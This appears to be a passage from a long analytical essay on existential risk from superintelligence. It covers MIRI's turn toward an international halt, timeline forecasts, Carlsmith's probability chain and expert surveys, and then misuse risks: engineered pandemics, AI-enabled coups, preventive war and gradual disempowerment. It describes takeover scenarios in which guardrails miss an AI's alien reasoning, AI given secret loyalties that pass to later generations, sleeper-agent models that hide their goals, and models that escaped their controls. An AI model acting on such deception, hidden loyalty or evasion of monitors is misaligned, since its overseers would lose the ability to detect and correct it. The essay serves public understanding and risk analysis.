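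A longer halt would need governments to act. Yudkowsky and colleagues predicted in 2010 that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce, because AI offers large benefits and gives an advantage to whoever has it. Condon's report partly supports this prediction. President Donald Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety. But Trump thinks the fears are overblown, and he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China.

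Others were more hopeful. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord said he thought both a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China were possible. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with OpenAI on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also says that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

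On the same day, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out the proposal in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact could reach the main competitors, the United States and China, because both belong to the G20. Disclosure and independent checks might give each side some of the trust it needs in Conitzer's second game. So far the compact is only a proposal, and it asks for human oversight, which is much less than a halt.

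### From solving it first to not building it

In 2013, MIRI wrote that it worried less about bad actors than about nobody knowing how to build a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences. At the time, it therefore saw the main task as doing the research, rather than trying to stop anyone.

By January 2024 MIRI had reversed these priorities. Its first priority in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It continued some technical research, but had become more pessimistic that this would succeed soon enough unless governments gave researchers more time.

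The new strategy follows from the same argument about lead times. Someone who fears that the research will finish too late can try to speed it up or delay AI. In the example above, researchers who start a 20-year project in year 20 have a 50% chance of finishing too late. If a treaty delays AI by ten years in every case and the research continues, that chance falls to 30%.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took this case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. Much of their case rests on developers having only one attempt. Developers have to align the AI while it is still too weak to kill them, using evidence from that stage, and they find out whether they succeeded only after it becomes powerful enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which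 engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch.

Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a story about how an AI might take over. Conitzer points out that the AI in the story comes to think in a language whose content differs from human ideas, as the language of science differs from that of folk theory. Guardrails designed to detect bad thoughts then stop working, because they weren't built to recognise thoughts of this kind. To prevent such an outcome, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to supervise computing power, with a limit as low as eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

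Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued in her review *More Was Possible* (2025) that the book's claim about a single attempt depends on AI becoming vastly more capable in a sudden leap. Yudkowsky used to defend this assumption at length, but she found that the book hardly does. If progress is gradual, researchers can study a long series of systems, each only a little weaker than the next.

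This is a good objection to the certainty in the title. Gradual progress would still lead to a first system that could defeat humanity, and that system might behave differently because it had that ability. But researchers would have much better evidence about it than engineers have about a probe they have tested only on the ground. The events of 2026 fit Collier's picture in one respect, since the models that escaped their controls did limited damage and gave their developers a reason to improve.

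Yudkowsky and Soares also need to answer an argument Yudkowsky helped make in 2010, that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce. Chips are easier to count than ideas, which helps, but AI's benefits and the advantage it gives whoever has it have only grown since then. A government that agreed with them about the danger would have good reason to sign anyway, but one that thought disaster very unlikely could accept everything they say about lead times and still refuse.

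## How soon and how likely: the estimates and what they rest on

How much a government should give up for such a treaty depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. People have been publishing predicted arrival dates for sixty years, and most of the early ones have passed.

### Dates that came and went

In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but one miss is weak evidence against a forecast that claimed only better-than-even odds. Someone who gives many events a 60% chance should expect about four in ten of them not to happen.

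Yudkowsky's early dates for the "Singularity" (here, the arrival of minds smarter than human ones) were closer, and he kept changing them. In September 1999 he wrote in *Re: Singularity?*, a mailing-list message, that AI researchers would need until 2020 "if I'm not running things", and that he would like it done by 2005. On the first day of 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a target date of 2010, provided that work began soon. In *The Plan to Singularity* itself, he promised to explain why 2005 would be better.

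A year later a reader recalled the predicted date as 2035, then 2025, and now 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 was now "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity", mainly because he thought he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of at least a thousand. Brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, so he reasoned that the brain uses huge numbers of them at once to do what a fast chip could do one step at a time.

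The dates of 2005 and 2010 were targets, so missing them shows only that a plan failed. The range ending in 2020 was a forecast, and it was wrong. A forecast by Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the word "Singularity", has done better so far. He said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by that schedule in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

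Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not depend on his predicted date, so getting the date wrong leaves it as strong or weak as it was before the century ended. Similarly, a geologist who wrongly expects an earthquake by 2010 may still be right that the town's houses would collapse in one.

Sometimes, though, the date and the argument rest on the same belief. Yudkowsky expected the Singularity to arrive around 2008 because he thought a few people with modest computers could bring it about. He still held much the same belief in his 2008 debate with Hanson, where he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement" that learns to reprogram itself. The failure of the early dates is some evidence against that picture, and so against a sudden leap by a single small project, but it isn't evidence about whether a capable machine would have good goals.

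In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel advised people not to give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has studied the subject for a long time. He saw in Yudkowsky a habit of confident, dramatic predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would probably wipe out humanity unless superintelligence came first. By his own recollection, Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at around 50% in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he was writing as if it were virtually 100%. Garfinkel admitted that he had picked unflattering examples and that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast. The advice is sound even so, but it applies to Yudkowsky's numbers, and Garfinkel still recommended reading his arguments.

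### What the current forecasts predict

Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what had happened over the previous 18 months. The public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

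Todd himself underestimated how fast AI would improve. He expected it to reach 97% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic output. Forecasters seem to have been worse at predicting what AI could do than how soon it would affect the economy.

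The earliest of the prominent forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AIs and fire all its human researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without its AIs. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Less than three months earlier, the group member who expected the superhuman researcher soonest had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

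The group changed its mind mainly because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. They checked the new date with several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's figure, gave February 2027. The methods share much of their evidence, including reports by Anthropic's staff about how much AI helps them, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The group has also revised its estimates quickly before. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario *AI 2027*. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%.

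The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

A much later date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of its regular panel in April and May 2026. The panel considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as an AI system that people can buy and that does two things:

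- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. News stories tend to leave out this condition. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These results are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

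Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, their own employer. They found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, compared with 5% of American workers, expect AI to be capable of at least 80% of their current work by the same year.

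*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, reports that the survey reached 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the employees. The two groups seem to reason alike about the economy. In both, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect more unemployment, to about the same degree.

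Anthropic's staff have seen more of what AI can do, which is a reason to listen to them. But people who expect AI to change the world soon are also more likely to take a job there, and the staff do the kind of work that AI does best. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less.

### How far definitions explain the spread

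Rewording a question can move the forecast date by decades, even when the respondents come from the same group. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the survey asked about machines taking over every occupation, the forecast didn't reach an even chance until 2116, as DailyAI reported. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap comes from how people respond to the two descriptions, not from any theory of how AI will develop.

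The 2027 and 2050 forecasts also differ partly because they define the milestone differently. An AI that replaces researchers at one company has mastered one occupation, and the company might never sell it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a product that could do every occupation done mainly with the mind, at a limited price. Someone could consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and AGI, as the panel's question defined it, ten years later.

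But the AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That requires more skill than the panel's definition of AGI, although it sets no condition on price, and the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two forecasts really do disagree, perhaps partly because the panel answered months before METR published its assessment. The rest of the disagreement is probably about whether an AI that can do AI research would quickly learn to do everything else, which depends on how much each gain in ability helps produce the next.

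None of these milestones is superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and none is a catastrophe. In a separate wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, the same panel estimated the chance of harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI will drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Harm on this scale can be far smaller than extinction, since a bad train crash can kill 50 people, so readers can infer almost nothing about the chance of extinction from these figures.

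### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to calculate the risk of catastrophe is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six happen by 2070.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
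|---|---|---|
| People become able, at a feasible cost, to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making such AI safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making unsafe AI that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
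| This ends with practically all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Expecting advanced AI sooner cannot explain the whole increase. Even if the first two steps were certain, the probabilities of the other four would multiply to only 9.9%, so he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of those four.

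Small changes in the probabilities of the steps can change the product a lot. Raising every probability by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives a product of 12.7%, while lowering every one by ten points gives 1.6%. Nobody can reliably tell 40% from 50% on a question like the third, so the result is uncertain by a factor of about eight even for someone who accepts the whole framework.

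Yudkowsky objects that multiplying a long chain of probabilities pushes the final estimate down, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". People seldom give a step 98%, even when it deserves that much, and ten steps at 80% each give 11%, whatever the steps are. People also forget to judge each later step as if the earlier ones had happened. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people would have proved worse at controlling it than they had hoped, so the next step should look likelier than it does today. A chain also describes only one route to disaster, and other routes would add to the total.

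The same method can also make the risk look high. Suppose survival requires developers to see the danger, delay building the AI, find a way to make it safe, apply that method correctly and persuade their rivals to do the same. If each step has an 80% chance, humanity has a 33% chance of survival and the risk is 67%. A pessimist and an optimist can use equally moderate numbers and reach opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome they break into steps. Carlsmith guarded against part of the problem by making each estimate conditional on the earlier steps. The other safeguard is to ask whether the final figure seems right, but that relies on the unaided judgment that the chain was supposed to improve.

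The chain is more useful for locating a disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of disaster if somebody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, so the fair comparison is with Carlsmith's last four steps, which together come to about 10%. Even this comparison is rough, because the AI in Carlsmith's story need not be superintelligent. For those four steps to give 95%, each would have to be nearly 99% likely. That would be extraordinary confidence in four separate steps, but less so if the steps have a common cause. Someone who believes that developers cannot control which goals an AI ends up with, and that the AI will be able to defeat everyone, will expect the steps to happen together. The near-certainty then depends on those two beliefs, and the evidence for them supports much less than 99% confidence.

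### What a survey of experts measures

In the 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high estimates. A newspaper could therefore accurately report the typical researcher's estimate as one in twenty or the average estimate as about one in six.

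The wording of the question affected these estimates too. A different group of respondents judged the chance that people would be unable to control advanced AI and would go extinct or lose power as a result. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though the narrower outcome is only one of the ways advances in AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

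The estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5% when the audience at a Harvard event was asked a slightly altered version of the question before the event began. Its explanations include the changed wording, more than two years of progress in AI, and the fact that people choose which events to attend. Researchers select themselves too. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may decide not to build it, and someone who finds the question silly may not respond. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that critics have underestimated how robust the survey's methods are.

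Even a perfect sample would not provide a base rate. Insurers can estimate how likely a driver is to crash because millions of people have driven cars, but nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so a figure such as 5% measures only how strongly someone believes something. Averaging many beliefs removes the errors that differ from person to person but keeps the ones people share. More than a thousand researchers were decades off in their forecasts about mathematics, and surveying ten thousand would not have corrected the error.

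These surveys are still evidence that many of the people who know the technology best do not regard the danger as negligible, so it is hard to dismiss as an outsider's fantasy. But a government cannot learn from the surveys whether the true figure is nearer 2% or 20%.

### Large stakes and small chances

A decision may not need that much precision. Suppose the chance of extinction is only 1%, and $10 billion of research would reduce it to 0.99%. With eight billion people alive, that reduction of one in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. American government agencies commonly accept safety measures that cost millions of dollars for each death they prevent. By that standard, the research would be worth funding even if it were a hundred times less effective.

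The standard objection is that this kind of multiplication can justify anything. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim is almost sure the stranger is lying. But the stranger can always name a number of deaths so large that paying looks right, even after the victim multiplies it by the tiny chance that the threat is real. By the same reasoning, the victim would have to pay the next stranger too. Most people conclude that it is a mistake to let tiny probabilities of vast losses govern what they do, although philosophers disagree about why.

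Counting future generations makes the case for reducing existential risk more like Pascal's mugging. If 10^16 people might live later, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, so people could claim that almost any project is worth the money.

The objection is weak against the estimates of the overall risk, because 5% is not a tiny chance. People insure their houses against much less likely disasters. Yudkowsky put the danger at around 50% when MIRI was making its early arguments, so his case didn't rest on a tiny chance either.

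It applies more strongly to the other number in the calculation. The figure of one hundredth was an assumption, and nobody has measured how much any piece of research reduces the risk. Research might even raise it. The Singularity Institute began by trying to hasten the technology it later feared, and safety work can speed up AI development by making AI more useful. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the research lowers the risk by a hundredth and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected benefit falls to 160,000 lives, at $62,500 each, which is still cheap. If the chances are equal, the expected benefit is zero. If the research is slightly more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, it causes deaths on average, and the expected number of deaths grows with the number of lives at stake.

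## Compared with the deliberate use of AI to do harm

Money that governments spend on Friendliness research is not available for other dangers, and AI could also cause a catastrophe while doing exactly what somebody told it to do. A terrorist might use it to start a pandemic, an official might use it to seize power, and governments might go to war over it. Four questions help to compare these dangers with the Friendliness problem:

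1. Does the danger need an AI with harmful goals of its own?
2. Does it need an AI that improves itself?
3. Does it come as one decisive event, after which nobody can correct the mistake?
4. Would solving the Friendliness problem remove it?

| Danger | Harmful AI goals | Self-improvement | One decisive event | Removed by solving Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
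| Engineered pandemic | No | No | Unlikely | Only if a Friendly AI then prevents it |
| Seizure of power | No | No, but it helps | Possibly | Depends on whom the AI serves |
| War between states | No | No, but fear of it is a motive | Possibly | Only if rivals trust the result |

The last column depends on what "solving" means. If researchers know how to build a Friendly superintelligence but haven't built one, people can still misuse weaker AI. A Friendly superintelligence already running could probably prevent all of these dangers, but any of them could occur before it exists.

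### Why MIRI worried less about bad actors

In 2013 MIRI worried less about bad actors than about the lack of any way to give a self-modifying AI known, stable preferences. A developer's intentions affect the outcome only if the AI carries them out. Suppose a tyrant asks a superintelligence for an empire and a philanthropist asks another for a cure for cancer. If neither can control the machine's goals, both requests may end in the same disaster. Yudkowsky had written in 2004 that without a technical solution the designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome". In the story *With Folded Hands*, robots protect people from all harm and leave them no liberty. Yudkowsky thought this outcome unlikely, because anyone careless enough to choose such a goal would probably botch the technical work too, and the AI would kill everyone.

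A simple calculation shows when this ordering makes sense. Let t be the chance that developers can make a superintelligence do what they intend, and g the chance that they intend something good. If a good outcome needs both, and the two are independent, its probability is t × g. With t at 1% and g at 50%, that is 0.5%. Making every developer benevolent raises it only to 1%, while perfect control raises it to 50%. But with t at 90% and g still at 50%, the probability is 45%. Perfect control then adds only 5 percentage points, while perfect intentions add 45.

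The ordering reverses if control is much easier than MIRI expected. It also doesn't apply to AI that is too weak to take over the world but strong enough to help someone do great damage, since people can already direct such systems fairly well. MIRI expected slightly kinder researchers to make little difference, but it was comparing two projects whose AIs would both work out the right goal by studying people. A project whose AI simply obeys its owner could produce a very different world.

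MIRI staff now give these dangers more space. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) was written on behalf of MIRI's technical governance team, not MIRI as a whole. It still calls loss of control the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon, but its core risks also include misuse, war and authoritarian "lock-in", a harmful state of affairs that nobody can later change.

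### Pandemics

A disease spreads by itself, so a small group could do far more harm with one than with a bomb. Lack of skill is one of the main obstacles for such a group, and AI might supply some of the skill it lacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise but released a chemical weapon in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The paper argues that a similar group with AI assistance could do much worse. It suggests that an engineered disease could be deadlier than the Black Death, a natural disease that killed about half of Europe, and that defenders would probably lag behind because cures take a long time to develop.

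Studies of whether AI would help someone carry out a biological attack have had mixed results. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites two studies in which groups with a language model did not produce significantly more workable attack plans than groups with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise reports that controlled studies found limited evidence of extra help from general-purpose models, and mixed evidence for laboratory tasks. But according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 gave novices notable help in Anthropic's own trials, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

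A written plan is also a poor measure of what someone can do. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out a large gap between describing a biological threat and carrying it out, especially for people without relevant expertise. Automated laboratories might narrow that gap.

Two reports from 2026 are worrying, but neither shows that a group with murderous aims could use AI to create viruses or enhance pathogens or toxins. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, reports that scientists have used AI to produce new viruses, and argues that there is still time to build layers of defence. The viruses show what experts can do with AI. According to Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins.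 These cases show that some people with something to hide are asking for help.

MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) notes that the heads of AI companies name AI-designed bioweapons as one way humanity might end, while quite a few scientists consider existing protective measures sufficient. Companies can't simply remove the dangerous knowledge, because much of it is also useful. Chivers (2026) reports in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* that a Google DeepMind researcher made this point about vaccines.

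Some people argue that a pandemic could be existential because past diseases are a poor guide. Nobody designed those diseases to kill as many people as possible, and the collapse of farming and medicine might kill many of those whom the disease spared. But extinction would be very hard to cause. A disease that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million alive, and one that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000. Under Bostrom's definition, even that would be existential only if the survivors could never recover. A virus also can't search for people who are hiding, or work out how to defeat a new vaccine before anyone makes it, as a hostile superintelligence might.

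Teaching one AI to refuse does not solve the problem while others are available. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, can cheaply undo the restraints its developers trained into it with a small amount of further training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that software for planning and using outside tools may also enable help that the model alone would refuse to give.

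### A coup without soldiers

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check on power. They have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They describe three ways in which it could help someone seize a state:

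- A head of state could have military AI built to obey him personally, perhaps by arguing that he is the armed forces' lawful commander.
- The head of an AI company could give its AI a secret loyalty. The AI could pass this on to each generation it helps to build, including the one that the army eventually buys.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or develop weapons.

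A coup might not need much of the army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030, the largest AI company might have computers that perform about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers at once. That range spans a factor of ten thousand, although Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible. Even a million AI workers running around the clock would give one person an unusual amount of help.

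The evidence so far concerns what such a coup would require. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that somebody would probably notice an attempt to put it into a prominent model. Power over AI was already fairly concentrated. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Still, power divided among three competing companies is much less concentrated than power held by one person, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

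Self-improvement would make a coup easier. If AI progress sped up greatly, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in ability. A company whose AI did all the research would also have fewer employees who might notice a plot and report it.

A coup could be an existential catastrophe if it happened in the country that led the world in AI. The new rulers might use that lead to dominate every other country, then use AI to stay in power indefinitely. Most people might survive, but a permanent tyranny could prevent humanity from achieving most of what it otherwise might have, which would meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe.

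Making a regime permanent is much harder than staging a coup. Davidson and colleagues point out that if the plotters control only one country, others could stop them from making their rule permanent. The rulers would also need an AI whose goal stayed the same through every upgrade and replacement, which is the invariant Yudkowsky wanted for a Friendly AI. Without that invariant, the machines might eventually take power from the rulers. A dictator would therefore have to solve much more of the Friendliness problem to make the regime last forever than to rule for thirty years.

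### War to stop a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping control would let the rival dominate everyone else. They therefore expect the great powers to threaten to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects, and call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

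Sabotage could start with spying and secret tampering with a training run. If that failed, a country might openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building. The last step would be a wider war.

The evidence comes mostly from the history of nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, but a secret attack using the computer worm Stuxnet did damage Iran's nuclear facilities. These cases show that leaders take preventive attacks seriously but often decide against them.

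Better control over AI may do little to reduce the motive for war. Suppose, for illustration, that a government rates its loss at 100 if a rival's superintelligence escapes control, 80 if the rival controls it and dominates the world, and 50 if the government goes to war to stop the project. Its expected loss from doing nothing is then between 80 and 100, so war is the smaller loss however likely the rival is to keep control. But if the AI would serve everyone when it works as intended, the 80 becomes zero, and war is the smaller loss only if the chance of losing control is above 50%. This can prevent a war only if the government believes its rival's claim that the AI would serve everyone.

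A war over AI could be existential if it became nuclear. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers that countries rely on to retaliate. A country that expected to lose this ability might attack while it still could. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI projects may become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Countries could then stop each other's projects only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

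Hendrycks and colleagues think the conflict could stay much smaller. They expect cyberattacks to be enough, and they recommend that countries build data centres far from cities, agree to inspections and state in advance how they would respond to particular acts. Successful sabotage would delay superintelligence, which might even give people more time to solve the Friendliness problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended the plan against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a standoff as high. The plan works only if each country can see what the other is building and stop it in time, which they doubt will always be possible. Even a nuclear war might leave survivors who could eventually rebuild.

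### Obeying its makers or serving everyone

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a tradeoff between the risk that an AI takes power for itself and the risk that it helps its owners take power. People can't use an AI for a long and complicated plan if it doesn't reliably do what they want. Making the AI obedient removes the first risk, but it also removes this obstacle for a would-be dictator. Partial success might leave both risks in place, if the AI obeyed well enough to carry out one catastrophic order but not well enough to be safe.

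They do not think the tradeoff is unavoidable. An AI that serves only one group may harm people outside it, because its goals give no weight to their interests. This problem does not arise if the AI serves everyone whose interests matter morally.

The Friendliness texts had this wider aim. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky argued that even a selfish person should want the programmers to ignore Dennis, unless that person can take Dennis's place. An AI with the wider aim should refuse to help a company's chief executive overthrow the government, or a terrorist start a pandemic, because almost everyone else would object. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have also noted that this approach reduces the incentive to build superintelligence first. If everyone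 gets much the same result whoever wins, there is less reason to race or to bomb whoever is ahead.

However, an AI that won't take orders from its programmers might not accept their corrections either. An obedient AI would let them try again if they had described humanity's wishes slightly wrongly. They could keep a way to override the AI, but whoever controlled the override could use it to seize power. The programmers also have to choose the AI's first definition of what people would want, and Yudkowsky admitted that the AI's starting conditions would have a large effect on humanity.

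Davidson and colleagues found a similar difficulty in writing rules for AI. If an AI follows what the people who wrote its rules meant, it might act on intentions that nobody else could find in the text. Giving a committee the final say over what the rules mean might let it stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues suggest that an AI might instead predict what the committee's members would decide if they were all acting in good faith, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea and just as hard to define.

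The technical work doesn't determine who benefits, either. Solving two of the problems Yudkowsky listed in 2005, keeping an invariant and translating an intention into one, would help a tyrant as much as a philanthropist. Only the problem of how to "intend something good" separates them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the developers of one alignment method, constitutional AI, who acknowledged that their method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". If MIRI's 2013 research programme had been more successful, the character of the people using its results would have mattered more.

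Restricting who can use powerful AI reduces some dangers and increases others. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low under a single American government project, because fewer people would have access, but they rate the risks of war and lock-in as high. Under light regulation of many companies, they rate misuse as high and the other two as moderate. Davidson and colleagues would share AI's planning and strategy skills widely, so that no small group had a monopoly on them, but keep military research under government supervision. They also want armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that secretly loyal AI from one company could not control enough weapons for a coup.

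## Risks that need no single runaway mind

People could lose control of their future without anyone, human or machine, setting out to take it from them. These dangers differ from a pandemic, a coup or a war, in which somebody gives a harmful order, but the same four questions apply to them.

### Institutions that stop needing people

A government that treats its people badly usually suffers consequences, because workers strike, soldiers refuse orders, taxpayers leave or voters choose someone else. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this pressure by giving institutions a competitive alternative to people in almost everything, from office work and decision-making to art and companionship. They call the result gradual disempowerment, which requires neither a sudden jump in AI ability nor a conspiracy among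 AI systems.

Suppose a country gets 80% of its tax revenue from wages, so that a general strike would soon bankrupt the government. It might then go through these steps:

1. Companies replace their staff with AI because rivals that have done so charge less.
2. Taxes on wages shrink to 5% of revenue, and the government lives on taxes from a few AI companies. A general strike is now a nuisance.
3. AI takes over the work of clerks, police and soldiers, so fewer people inside the state can refuse an order.
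4. People still vote, but AI produces most of the news and entertainment that shape their opinions, and it drafts the laws their representatives pass.
5. People try to reverse all this, but they have less money and less influence over the state than they had at the start.

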